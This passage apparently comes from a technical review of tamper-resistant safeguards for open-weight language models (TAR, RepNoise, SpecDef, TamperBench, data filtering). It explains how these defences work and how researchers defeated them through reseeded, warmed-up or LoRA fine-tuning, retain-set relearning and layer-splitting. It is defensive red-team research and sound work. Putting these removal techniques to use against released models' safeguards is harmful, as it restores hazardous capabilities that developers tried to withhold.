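A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune a model on biology papers can train the model to resist that attack before releasing it. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks throughout training and adjusts the model so that they fail. TAR is the method that Che and colleagues' brief fine-tuning hardly affected. Other researchers later defeated it with longer attacks, and its inventors reduced the number of fine-tuning steps they said it could withstand.

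### Training against a simulated attacker

TAR begins with ordinary unlearning. Tamirisa and colleagues assigned each token a fixed random vector, then trained the model on hazardous text to align its activations at every layer with the current token's vector. A prediction loss on harmless text protects the model's other abilities. The method is similar to RMU, which uses a single random vector at one layer.

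The next stage puts one training loop inside another. The inner loop copies the model's current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy handles other hazardous text, then changes θ so that a copy attacked in the same way would do worse. It discards the copy and starts again. For the biology safeguard, this happened 750 times, which required 48,000 steps of simulated attack. The outer loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

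λ_TR · [average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after the simulated fine-tuning, and L_TR is low when the attacked model fails on hazardous text. The retain loss depends on θ itself, because honest users need the unattacked model to work. It combines the prediction loss on harmless text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and its activations before this stage began. The two λ coefficients set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

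Calculating exactly how a change in θ would affect the attacked copy means tracing the change through all 64 steps, which is impractical for a model of this size. The attacked weights are attack(θ) = θ + Δ, where Δ is the total change that the attack makes. TAR treats Δ as fixed, computes the gradient at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones. For example, if the attack moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.29, and the gradient there indicates that raising the weight by 0.01 would make the attacked copy fail more badly, the program raises the original weight from 0.31 to 0.32. This approximation ignores the fact that a different starting weight would also change the path of the attack.

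An obvious choice for L_TR is the attacker's own prediction loss with its sign flipped. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up during the first few steps, but the loss stayed low at later steps. They got better results by rewarding uncertainty. The uncertainty of a model's next-token probabilities p is their entropy,

H = −Σ p · log p

which is highest when every token is equally likely. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so its maximum entropy is log(128,256), or about 11.76. With this choice, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of the inner loop.

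### Results on biology and the cost to other subjects

Tamirisa and colleagues trained separate versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to resist attacks that try to recover biology, chemistry and cybersecurity knowledge. They attacked the biology version in 26 ways, each with 500 steps of fine-tuning. The attacks differed in their training text, optimiser, step size and number of examples per step, and in whether they trained all the weights or only a LoRA correction. The table gives percentage accuracy. The MMLU column excludes biology-related subjects, and the last column gives the average accuracy across the 26 attacks.

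| Model | MMLU, other subjects | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR's first stage only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR's second stage only | 62.5 | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| TAR with a low λ_TR | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

RMU's score nearly returned to the original, while TAR's rose by only seven points. The chemistry and cybersecurity versions of TAR also ended below 29% on average, compared with 47.8% and 46.4% for the undefended model. But the biology safeguard lowered the model's score on other subjects by 12.6 points. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost about 30% of its margin over chance on those subjects.

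With the second stage alone, fine-tuning on biology lowered the model's biology accuracy from 47.3% to 35.5%. Tamirisa and colleagues found that when TAR kept the biology score low after an attack, the model did badly on other subjects too. The attacks had apparently broken the model, so the low biology score doesn't show that the biology knowledge was gone. The researchers consider this acceptable, since it is up to the attacker to keep the model working. But an attacker who ruins one copy can start again from the downloaded file with different settings.

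The damage can also affect honest users. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that someone whose training data happens to include text like the forget set may end up with a poor model. To check that ordinary fine-tuning still works, they trained the biology version on economics texts. Its score on MMLU's economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while WMDP-Bio rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The chemistry version also gained about four points in economics, and its chemistry score fell slightly. These runs used steps a tenth the size of those in many of the attacks, so they are weak evidence about users who train more aggressively.

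Tamirisa and colleagues also used TAR to protect refusals, with weaker results. After fine-tuning, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against ordinary Llama 3. Even before fine-tuning, TAR had made the model easier to manipulate by prompting, which succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and 14.7% against ordinary Llama 3.

### The same attacks with different random seeds

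The first version of the paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and reported tests of up to 5,000 steps. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) checked this in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* by repeating three of the original attacks on the published biology model, using the original code and running each attack for 1,000 steps. They changed only the random seed, a number that here sets the order of the training text.

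Tamirisa and colleagues reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third brought WMDP-Bio accuracy to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The original figures fell within the range of their results, but the most successful run of each attack brought accuracy above 60%. Zhang's 2025 MIT thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reports the same inconsistency, with one attack on TAR succeeding from some starting conditions and failing from others.

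An attacker who holds the weights can repeat the attack and keep the best run, so an average over seeds is a poor measure of what the attacker can do.

Tamirisa and colleagues found an error in their own tests. A software library had replaced the seeds they chose with a default seed, so the test attacks went through the text in orders that the simulated attacks in TAR's training had already used. They corrected this and ran a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed high for about 500 steps in every run, and after that the runs diverged. The correction raised the average biology score after an attack from 31.3% to 35.2%.

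Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) also narrowed the claim when they published a version at a conference under the same title. In the abstract, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", and their example of a reasonable attack is 500 steps. At 64 examples per step and 256 tokens per example, the limit they used for one of their text collections, 500 steps process about 8 million tokens. This is roughly 40 times as many as in Che and colleagues' longest attack, which helps explain why TAR looked strong in that comparison. But it is only about 1/37 of what O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their own models.

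### Attacks with small changes

An attacker has no reason to use the settings that the developer tested. Qi and colleagues looked at what happened to the attacker's loss when TAR worked, and found that it jumped in the first few steps because the gradients there were extremely large. They suspect that these gradients caused changes to the weights that were large enough to wreck the model. So they made the first steps of the attack much smaller. The loss then fell smoothly to nearly zero, and the attack recovered most of the lost WMDP-Bio accuracy every time. The defence seems to have relied on making the start of fine-tuning unstable, which an attacker can prevent with a standard precaution. (Rosati and colleagues prove a more general limit on defences that try to slow fine-tuning down.)

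Switching from the original training program to a widely used one also made the attacks succeed more consistently. Training a LoRA correction instead of all the weights had the same effect, as Tamirisa and colleagues had already found. The LoRA attack is a particular problem for the defence because an attacker with little computing power would probably use LoRA anyway.

Qi and colleagues could also largely restore the biology score by fine-tuning only on TAR's retain set, the text whose content the model was supposed to keep. They conclude that the hazardous material was still in the weights. This is good evidence of suppression, though a comparison with a model never taught the material would have made it stronger. A labelling program had sorted the text by whether it was about cell biology, so the retain set may still have included text relevant to other biology questions.

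The first published version of the biology model also had a weakness that could be exploited without fine-tuning. The standard test takes the most probable of four answer letters as the model's answer, and the model scored at chance on it. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in Llama 3's usual chat format, the model answered in sentences. GPT-4o and human graders matched each answer to an option, and accuracy was above 45%. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, so this result alone does not prove that the model had biology knowledge, but it does show that the chance-level score depended on the test's format.

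Tamirisa and colleagues traced this problem to contaminated training data. The conversations they had used as harmless text contained a significant amount of forget-set material, so one part of the training taught what another part was meant to remove. A new model trained on cleaned data no longer had the weakness. But Qi and colleagues found that it was overly sensitive to harmless biology questions and lost more ability on a wider range of tasks than the original evaluation had covered. All the fine-tuning results above come from this second model, so cleaning the data did not protect it from longer attacks.

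RepNoise, another defense against harmful fine-tuning, also proved weaker than first reported. The RepNoise paper had reported that the defended model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but its code kept those examples in a fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and repeated the attack five times, the most harmful result nearly matched that of the undefended model at two of the three step sizes. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples also undid much of the protection.

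### Sampled attacks and the worst case

TAR could not have guaranteed resistance even if the training had worked as intended. A claim of removal depends on the worst attack within the budget, whereas TAR minimises an average over a handful of attacks. The biology training used six, combining three choices of text with two step sizes. An attacker with five options for each of six settings can choose from 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so training against six and testing 26 leaves nearly all of them untried. Similar attacks often have similar effects, so the untried ones are not all independent threats, but changing the first few steps was enough to turn a failing attack into a reliable one.

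Tamirisa and colleagues saw the problem during development, when a two-stage attack that combined hazardous and harmless text defeated earlier versions of TAR. They added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated attacks, and the table shows the effect on accuracy, in percent.

| Simulated attacks in training | WMDP-Bio after the two-stage attack | WMDP-Bio averaged over all 26 attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
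| Without the two-stage attack | 58.7 | 44.9 |
| With the two-stage attack | 29.7 | 35.2 |

The two-stage attacks in the test ran for 500 steps and used the texts in the opposite order from the attack used in training, so the protection extended beyond that exact attack. The TAR paper presents this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time, though this works only for weaknesses found before release.

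The average over test attacks also hides the worst case. Of the 26 attacks on biology, 20 used the same forget-set text, and only two used LoRA. If, hypothetically, 24 attacks left the model at 33% and the two LoRA attacks brought it to 60%, the average would be 35%. That looks like a success, although anyone who used LoRA would get most of the knowledge back. Qi and colleagues criticise the original evaluation on these grounds.

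A developer can make a model more resistant by simulating longer attacks during training. When Tamirisa and colleagues varied the inner loop from 8 to 64 steps, longer loops kept the attacker's loss high for longer. Training against 64 steps protected the model for about 500 steps of attack. But the developer has to compute each extra simulated step 750 times, while the attacker runs a longer attack only once. The simulation takes even more compute for larger models, a problem that Tamirisa and colleagues leave to future work.

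Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state their claims the way makers of safes do. One safe rating, for example, means that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs more than 15 minutes to break in. A developer making a comparable claim for TAR would specify the kind of fine-tuning, the number of steps and the range of settings, and report the worst result from several runs. Attacks outside the specification, such as Kuo and colleagues' training-free attacks, would need separate tests.

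### Other ways to set the budget

Simulating a whole attack at every training step is expensive. Sharpness-aware unlearning replaces it with the single most damaging small change to the weights. In the notation used earlier for unlearning, the developer minimises

[max over changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ)] + α · L_retain(θ)

The budget, ρ, is the distance the attacker may move the weights. If the program could find the true maximum, the result would cover every attack within that distance, whatever text or optimiser the attacker used. In practice it estimates the maximum, usually from one gradient step. The attacker can also move the weights further than ρ, so the claim is meaningful only if the developer knows how far realistic fine-tuning moves them.

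Xiao and colleagues' method makes forgetting depend on low-variance directions, which fine-tuning is slow to reverse. By their formula, a reversal that took six steps in the earlier example would take 600 along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. That would be a large improvement over RMU, but Qi and colleagues used more steps than that against TAR, and an attacker who took larger steps would need fewer than 600.

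### TamperBench and the state of testing in 2026

Claims like these are hard to compare because the developers of each defence choose their own attacks and measures. Casper and colleagues noted that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defences withstand several hundred. In *TAMPERBENCH*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) provided a common test by running nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Five of the models were published versions of Llama 3 with added defences, including TAR.

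TamperBench measures refusals, so its results are only indirect evidence about knowledge removal. A judging program scores replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether they comply and how specific and convincing they are. For each model and attack, an automatic search tried 40 settings. Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result among the settings that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by no more than 10% of its original value. This limit excludes attacks that make the model comply but damage it too much to give useful answers. Without the limit, some attacks on Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%.

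Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, but its MMLU-Pro score before any attack was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. About 0.08 of that loss came from failing to give answers in the requested format, and the rest from wrong answers. Another defended model used CRL, a contrastive method that trains a model to keep its activations on different kinds of text apart. CRL reduced the model's ability less than TAR did, but its worst score was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence. It helped more against harmless fine-tuning, where it lowered the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

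Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, so that the results would not depend on a few published files. Most left the average score under malicious attacks nearly unchanged. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The rebuilt defences used the original papers' settings, which might not suit a different model, so the team also searched for better settings for two of them.

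For that search, the team weakened the attack to at most 64 steps, with harmful examples making up only 2% of the training data. Against this weaker attack, a defence called Booster lowered the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, but on a Llama 3 model only from 0.56 to 0.41. A variant of TAR lowered the score on another Llama 3 model from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full-strength attack, the score was 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences, whether or not the team had tuned it.

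In preliminary tests, larger models were no harder to attack. Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA brought the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version to 0.83.

The gap between the weak and the full attack suggests a more modest use for these defences, which is to prevent users from removing a safeguard by accident. An ordinary user might unintentionally assemble a training set with a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, and Booster protected at least one model well against that. Someone trying to remove the safeguard can use a larger share of harmful examples and train for longer.

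## Slowing fine-tuning by changing the weights, and a proof of its limit

Researchers could find out how long TAR withstands fine-tuning only by attacking it, and later attacks were stronger than those in the original tests. Rosati and colleagues tried to predict a defence's strength before any attack. They asked what determines how many steps fine-tuning needs, and designed a change to the weights, spectral deformation (SpecDef), meant to raise this number as far as the developer likes. They then proved that an attacker who knows about such a change can undo it by making the model a few times larger.

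### Why a sharply curved loss needs small steps

Fine-tuning moves the weights against the gradient, and the learning rate η sets how far they move. Suppose a model has only two weights, x and y, and its loss is

ℓ = ½(a·x² + b·y²)

The loss is lowest when both weights are zero. The numbers a and b are curvatures, which measure how quickly the slope changes as each weight moves. One training step with learning rate η multiplies x by (1 − ηa) and y by (1 − ηb). If a and b are both 1, a learning rate of 1 reaches the minimum in a single step.

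Now suppose a is 1,000. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies x by −9, so x goes from 1 to −9 to 81 and the loss grows without limit. The learning rate has to stay below 0.002 to prevent this. At 0.001, x reaches zero in one step, but y shrinks by only 0.1% per step and takes about 4,600 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. The steep direction requires small steps, which make training slow in the flat direction.

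In a model with billions of weights, the curvatures form an enormous table of second derivatives called the Hessian. Its overall steepness limits the learning rate through the smoothness constant L. When the weights move a certain distance, the gradient changes by at most L times that distance, so L is at least as large as the Hessian's greatest curvature. With a learning rate of 1/L, Rosati and colleagues give the number of steps as

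k = (L · ‖θ₀ − θ\*‖)² / ε²

where θ₀ is the starting weights, θ\* is the weights where training would settle, and ε is how close to zero the gradient must get. Doubling L quadruples k. On a bowl-shaped loss, the best method that uses only gradients does better, because its number of steps grows with the square root of L. Even then, a millionfold increase in L means a thousand times as many steps.

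Rosati and colleagues present k as the number of steps an attacker needs, but they prove only that k steps are enough, not that fewer would fail. A larger L therefore weakens the guarantee that training will be fast, but it does not prove that any particular attack will be slow, which has to be tested experimentally.

The formula also suggests increasing the distance between θ₀ and θ\*, but a pretrained model's weights are already close to good weights for most tasks, and earlier attempts to move them further away did not work. Rosati and colleagues also considered trapping the attacker's training in a poor local minimum, a dip in the loss with lower values elsewhere. Such traps are rare in large networks and very hard to find, so the remaining option is to change L.

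### A factor of 1,000 and its inverse

A developer can raise L by enlarging weights. Take a chain of three layers with one weight each, whose output is w₃ · w₂ · w₁ · x. The slope of the output with respect to w₁ is w₃ · w₂ · x, so when w₃ changes, this slope changes at a rate of w₂ · x. That rate is a curvature, and making w₂ a thousand times larger makes it a thousand times larger.

Real layers are matrices, and a matrix stretches vectors by different amounts, called its singular values, in different directions. Rosati and colleagues prove that the Hessian's greatest curvature is at least the product of a weight matrix's largest singular value and several other factors. Some of these factors measure how well the directions of neighbouring matrices line up. If those directions line up badly, the bound can be close to zero, so a developer has to choose which matrices to change.

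Simply enlarging a weight matrix would ruin the model, so SpecDef adds a layer that cancels the change. It first splits a weight matrix W into its singular values Σ and the directions U and V that go with them:

W = U Σ Vᵀ

It then multiplies the largest singular values by a number α. If T is the matrix that does this multiplication and leaves the other singular values alone, the enlarged matrix W′ and the compensating layer C are

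W′ = U T Σ Vᵀ and C = U T⁻¹ Uᵀ

Multiplying them gives C · W′ = W, so the model's outputs stay the same.

For example, suppose a layer receives the activation (2, 3) and multiplies the first number by 0.5 and the second by 0.4, which gives (1, 1.2). With α = 1,000, SpecDef changes the 0.5 to 500, so the layer gives (1000, 1.2). The compensating layer multiplies the first number by 1/1,000 and leaves the second unchanged, so the next layer still receives (1, 1.2).

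The difference appears when someone trains the model. If a training step adds 0.001 to the original weight of 0.5, the first output rises from 1 to 1.002. If it adds 0.001 to the compensating weight, that weight doubles from 0.001 to 0.002, and the output doubles from 1 to 2. The attacker therefore needs much smaller steps to keep the model stable, and the other weights then hardly move. With a large enough α, the steps must be so small that rounding the weights erases them.

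The developer applies SpecDef once before release. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, took less than 15 seconds. In tests on a Llama model, scores on MMLU and three other general benchmarks changed by at most one point, even when α was set to one billion.

### Relearning at different learning rates

Rosati and colleagues compared SpecDef with ten earlier defences, nine of them applied to versions of Llama 3 with about 8 billion parameters. They split the WMDP-Bio questions into 1,020 for training and 255 for testing, and fine-tuned each model on the training questions for up to 510 steps of six questions each. They stopped early if the model scored above 60% on the test questions, or if its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, doubled. They did this with three random seeds at each of five learning rates.

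The table gives results for four of the learning rates, which are written as multiples of the lowest rate. Each cell shows the average final accuracy in percent, with the average number of steps in brackets. The row marked "NPO, sharpness-aware" combines NPO with sharpness-aware unlearning.

| Model | Before attack | Lowest rate | 5 times | 10 times | 30 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
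| Llama, no unlearning | 48.2 | 60.7 (93) | 65.1 (30) | 62.9 (20) | 60.9 (10) |
| ELM | 20.4 | 60.7 (120) | 63.5 (33) | 62.1 (23) | 67.1 (20) |
| RMU | 25.9 | 55.8 (510) | 62.5 (40) | 63.4 (30) | 65.1 (23) |
| Gradient difference | 22.7 | 44.4 (510) | 57.4 (223) | 61.6 (70) | 62.4 (50) |
| NPO | 28.2 | 50.6 (510) | 61.3 (66) | 61.6 (40) | 63.1 (46) |
| NPO, sharpness-aware | 27.5 | 45.6 (510) | 60.5 (73) | 62.6 (43) | 65.1 (63) |
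| TAR | 29.0 | 30.7 (510) | 60.9 (126) | 63.8 (66) | 61.8 (66) |
| Filtered model | 40.8 | not tested | not tested | 47.6 (510) | 61.8 (126) |
| ELM with SpecDef, α = 10,000 | 20.4 | 19.5 (10) | 17.1 (10) | 19.1 (10) | 19.5 (10) |

At the lowest learning rate, TAR's score rose by less than two points in 510 steps, while the ordinary Llama reached the target in 93. At five times that rate, TAR passed 60% after an average of 126 steps, or about 760 practice questions, and at ten times the rate it needed 66 steps. These runs also raised the learning rate gradually at the start, much like the precaution that Qi and colleagues had found to work against TAR. An evaluator who tested only the lowest rate would mistakenly conclude that TAR works, and would also considerably overestimate the strength of gradient difference and both versions of NPO.

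At the two highest rates in the table, every unlearned model without SpecDef passed 60% in 70 steps or fewer. The gain may not all be old knowledge, because the ordinary Llama scored only 48.2% before the attack. Che and colleagues measured 70% for a similar Llama model, so the two teams probably tested their models differently. Some of the gain may come from better test-taking.

The filtered model helps to separate these effects because O'Brien and colleagues trained it from scratch on text with hazardous biology removed. At the highest rate it also passed 60%, so reaching this score does not show that a model had kept the knowledge. But it took 126 steps, while the unlearned models took between 20 and 66. At a third of the highest rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the attack ended.

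This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filtered model is not a Llama model and Rosati and colleagues report that even its unfiltered counterpart learns little at the lower learning rates, which is why two cells in its row are empty. When they averaged the gradient over many more questions at each step, the filtered model passed 60% in about 200 steps at the learning rate where it had previously failed. Those steps used far more training examples, but the result shows that testing a single attack setting can mislead an evaluator about a filtered model too.

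### What happened to SpecDef

The SpecDef model broke within the first ten steps of every run. Its final scores are consistent with this, as they are below the 25% expected from guessing. Rosati and colleagues count breaking the model as a successful defence, since an attacker wants a model that works.

But a broken model is different from one that learns slowly. The theory predicts that an attacker could still train the model with a tiny learning rate and many steps. The experiments covered only learning rates at which the ordinary Llama learns, so they don't show how many steps such an attack would take.

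The multiplier also has to be large. With α at 1,000, attacks at the lowest rate ended at 42.4% on average, and not every run broke the model. The same multiplier seemed to speed up the attack in a separate test, which made gpt-oss-20b comply with harmful requests. The average number of steps fell from 580 to 16, though some of the runs had damaged the model. A slightly steeper loss gives larger gradients, which can help training as long as the steps remain stable. With α at 10,000, every run failed.

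An attacker might try an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the curvature it measures. Rosati and colleagues tested three, and all of them broke the model once α was large enough. Muon did best. It still reached 62% at one learning rate with α at 1,000, but failed at every rate with α at 100,000. In a network small enough for the team to compute the whole Hessian, the steepest curvature came from interactions between different weights. Many of these optimisers ignore such interactions to save computation.

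SpecDef hinders honest users because it interferes with all fine-tuning, and harmless fine-tuning is one of the main reasons people download open weights. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues had presented an earlier version, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, as a lock against training on any task. When the team tried quantization, a form of compression, as a possible attack, the model immediately became unstable. Someone who only wants to run the model on a laptop would presumably have the same trouble.

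SpecDef doesn't change the model's outputs, so it does nothing against an attacker who doesn't train the model. Any prompt that worked on the original still works. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes this criticism of tamper resistance in general, arguing that people who run a model themselves can change its prompts or internal activations much more easily than its weights.

### The limit theorem

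The defence depends on one very large factor, which an attacker can spread over several layers. For example, a factor of 1,000,000 can be split into a factor of 10 in each of six layers. No single layer then makes the loss extremely steep, and the model's outputs stay the same.

The theorem makes this precise. Let M be the largest singular value among a network's n weight matrices. For any whole number k, an attacker can reduce the largest singular value to

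M^(1/k)

by adding at most (k − 1) · n layers. The network then has about k times as many layers as before, so the cost grows linearly with k.

The defender gains little by choosing a larger multiplier. The attacker needs k = 6 to bring a factor of 1,000,000 down to 10. If the defender squares the factor to a trillion, the attacker needs k = 12, which means doubling the size of the model.

A second theorem shows that only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. It assumes that the inputs have a limited size and that the network's fixed components, such as its activation functions, cannot amplify signals or slopes much. A defender who wants arbitrarily slow training therefore has to enlarge the weight matrices, which leaves the model open to the layer attack. The proof is for simple feed-forward networks, but Rosati and colleagues argue that it extends to the attention and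 normalisation layers of modern language models under mild further assumptions. The attacker also has to know or guess that the developer has manipulated the curvature.

In the experiments, the attack worked about as well as the theorem predicts. Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to one layer of the ELM model and tried to restore its biology score, with these results:

| Multiplier α | Layers the attacker added | Factor left in each layer | Outcome |
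| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1 | 316 | 62% after 130 steps |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | model broke |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 100 | 60% after 100 steps |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2 | 1,000 | model broke |
| 1,000,000,000 | 3 | 178 | 61% after 30 steps |

The third column follows from the theorem by simple arithmetic. The attack succeeded when the remaining factor was 316 or less and failed when it was 1,000. Without SpecDef, the same attack took 80 steps.

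Undoing SpecDef takes more memory and computation when the developer has applied it to every layer, because moderate factors in many layers multiply together. The team tested this on a language model with 360 million parameters that had learned to refuse harmful requests. SpecDef more than doubled the model's size. The attacker then had to make the enlarged model about four times larger with α at 100,000, and about ten times larger, by the team's count, with α at ten million. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. Many home computers with a good graphics card could handle this. A similar increase in an 8-billion-parameter model would probably require rented machines, which would deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

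An attacker may not have to do even this much work against SpecDef as published. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could multiply the enlarged layer by its compensating layer to recover the original. They did not try to disguise the pair, because the theorem shows that a better-hidden version would still be vulnerable to the layer attack.

### Which defences the theorem covers

Rosati and colleagues write that the attack applies to any method that tries to maximise the time needed for harmful training, but their appendix supports a narrower claim. They measured the weight matrices of earlier defended models, including TAR, RMU and RepNoise, and found singular values close to those of the undefended Llama. These defences therefore don't work by raising the curvature through larger weights, and Rosati and colleagues say in the appendix that the theory does not rule them out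 as a class. The evidence against them comes from experiments like the one on learning rates.

The team suspects that several of these defences do the opposite and leave the model where the loss on hazardous text is unusually flat, so that small steps make little progress. To test this, they used a mild form of SpecDef as an attack, making the loss somewhat steeper. RMU then reached 60% in 23 steps at a learning rate where it had previously failed to do so in 510. TAR's average was 51.0% after 70 steps, up from 30.2% after 510, though at least one run broke the model. The undefended Llama also became faster to train, going from 100 steps to 20, so some of the improvement is unrelated to the defences.

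In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) combine steep curvature with plateaus, regions where the loss is nearly flat. They report that unlearned models treated this way resist relearning better and remain largely trainable for other purposes, which would fix one of SpecDef's main faults. But the layer attack may defeat the steep part of such a defence, and the sharpening that worked against RMU may defeat the flat part. A convincing test would have to include both attacks.

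Another option is to change the model's architecture. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) replaces some of a model's standard blocks with much deeper stacks of thin matrices and trains the new blocks to imitate the old ones. Ordinary fine-tuning recipes are unlikely to carry over to such a model. The theorem does not directly cover difficulties that come from depth rather than from large singular values. An attacker might be able to train standard blocks to imitate the deep ones, but that would be a form of distillation, which Rosati and colleagues exclude from their analysis.

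They suggest looking instead at encryption, or at hardware that verifies what is running on it. Either would probably restrict what people can do with a downloaded model, which would defeat part of the purpose of publishing weights. The theorem also doesn't cover data filtering, because an attacker has to supply any hazardous material the model never learned, however quickly the model can be trained.

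## Language models trained without the hazardous text

A developer can also leave hazardous text out of the training data so that the model never learns the material. O'Brien and colleagues trained one language model from scratch on all the text and others on filtered text, then fine-tuned them on biology papers as an attacker would. The models trained on filtered text learned some of the missing material but still scored below the unfiltered one. They can also be compared with models that had the knowledge removed after training.

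### A word list and a classifier

The training text was about 410 million web documents, or 500 billion tokens, followed by a final 50 billion tokens with more scientific papers and instructions. Checking every document with a language model would take a lot of compute, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered in two stages.

The first stage searches each document for 6,178 specialised terms. A large Llama model extracted these from about 15,000 papers in WMDP's forget set, and the team kept only terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and pass. In the second stage, a classifier checks the rest. It is a small language model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to judge what a text is about, so it can pass a leaflet that mentions pathogens only to tell people to cover their coughs.

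The word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous-topic papers in a test, but around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Building and running both stages added less than 1% to the computation needed to train a model.

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The "strong filter" discarded everything the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final phase. The "weak filter" did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase it used the classifier, which removed only 4.96%. The filtered models trained on a little of the remaining text twice, so that every model had the same amount of training.

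The table gives percentage accuracy. The biology columns use the team's two cleaner versions of WMDP-Bio. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

| Filter, main phase | Filter, final phase | WMDP-Bio, no shortcut questions | WMDP-Bio, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
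| Word list | Word list | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Word list | Both stages | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |

Filtering the training data reduced accuracy to about chance when answers were scored separately, and did little harm to general ability. The small differences between filters could be noise, since each biology test has only about 1,000 questions. On the multiple-choice version, the models trained on filtered data stayed 9 or 10 points above chance, so they either knew some of the biology or could still exploit patterns in the options.

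Filtering might also have removed so many exam questions that the models became worse at taking tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice examples that contained none of the hazardous biology. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

These models are weak by current standards. The unfiltered one scored 52.8% on the full WMDP-Bio, compared with 72.4% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, so filtering had less knowledge to keep out than it would in a stronger model. The filter was also unusually well matched to the test, because its word list came from the papers that WMDP's makers had used to write the questions. A developer who has to guess which facts an attacker will want can't expect such a good match.

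### Fine-tuning on 305 million tokens

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the forget set itself for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which is about 0.2% of the roughly 15,600 processor-hours it had taken to train one of the models.

Every model's biology score rose, but the filtered models still ended noticeably below the unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues call a safeguard tamper-resistant if the model still scores below the unfiltered baseline after the attack, and the filtered models passed this test. The team doesn't expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. The filtered models had little biology knowledge to recover, so they were learning it from the papers. The size of the remaining gap is hard to state exactly because the team published the scores after the attack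 as curves, without numbers.

The unfiltered model with circuit breaking (the method Che and colleagues tested as representation rerouting) did much worse. A small amount of fine-tuning on the papers brought its score back to the level without circuit breaking. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles also undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores.

This is close to the comparison in the working definition of removal. The circuit-broken model is U and the filtered model is N, and both had the same architecture, the same amount of training and the same attack. U quickly overtook N, so its weights must have held biological knowledge that N's did not, which means circuit breaking had suppressed that knowledge without removing it.

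O'Brien and colleagues report that filtered models resist 10,000 steps of training, but this result is an average of four runs at one learning rate, two of them with LoRA, rather than the worst case. Rosati and colleagues trained a filtered model on practice questions instead of papers and needed far fewer steps to push it past the unfiltered model's original score on the full WMDP-Bio, though some of that gain may come from better test-taking. The number of steps a model withstands therefore depends heavily on the training material and settings.

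O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many. Someone who can run 100 steps has the machine, the code and the skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data, and how hard that is depends on how much the attacker can collect from the public literature.

### Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model

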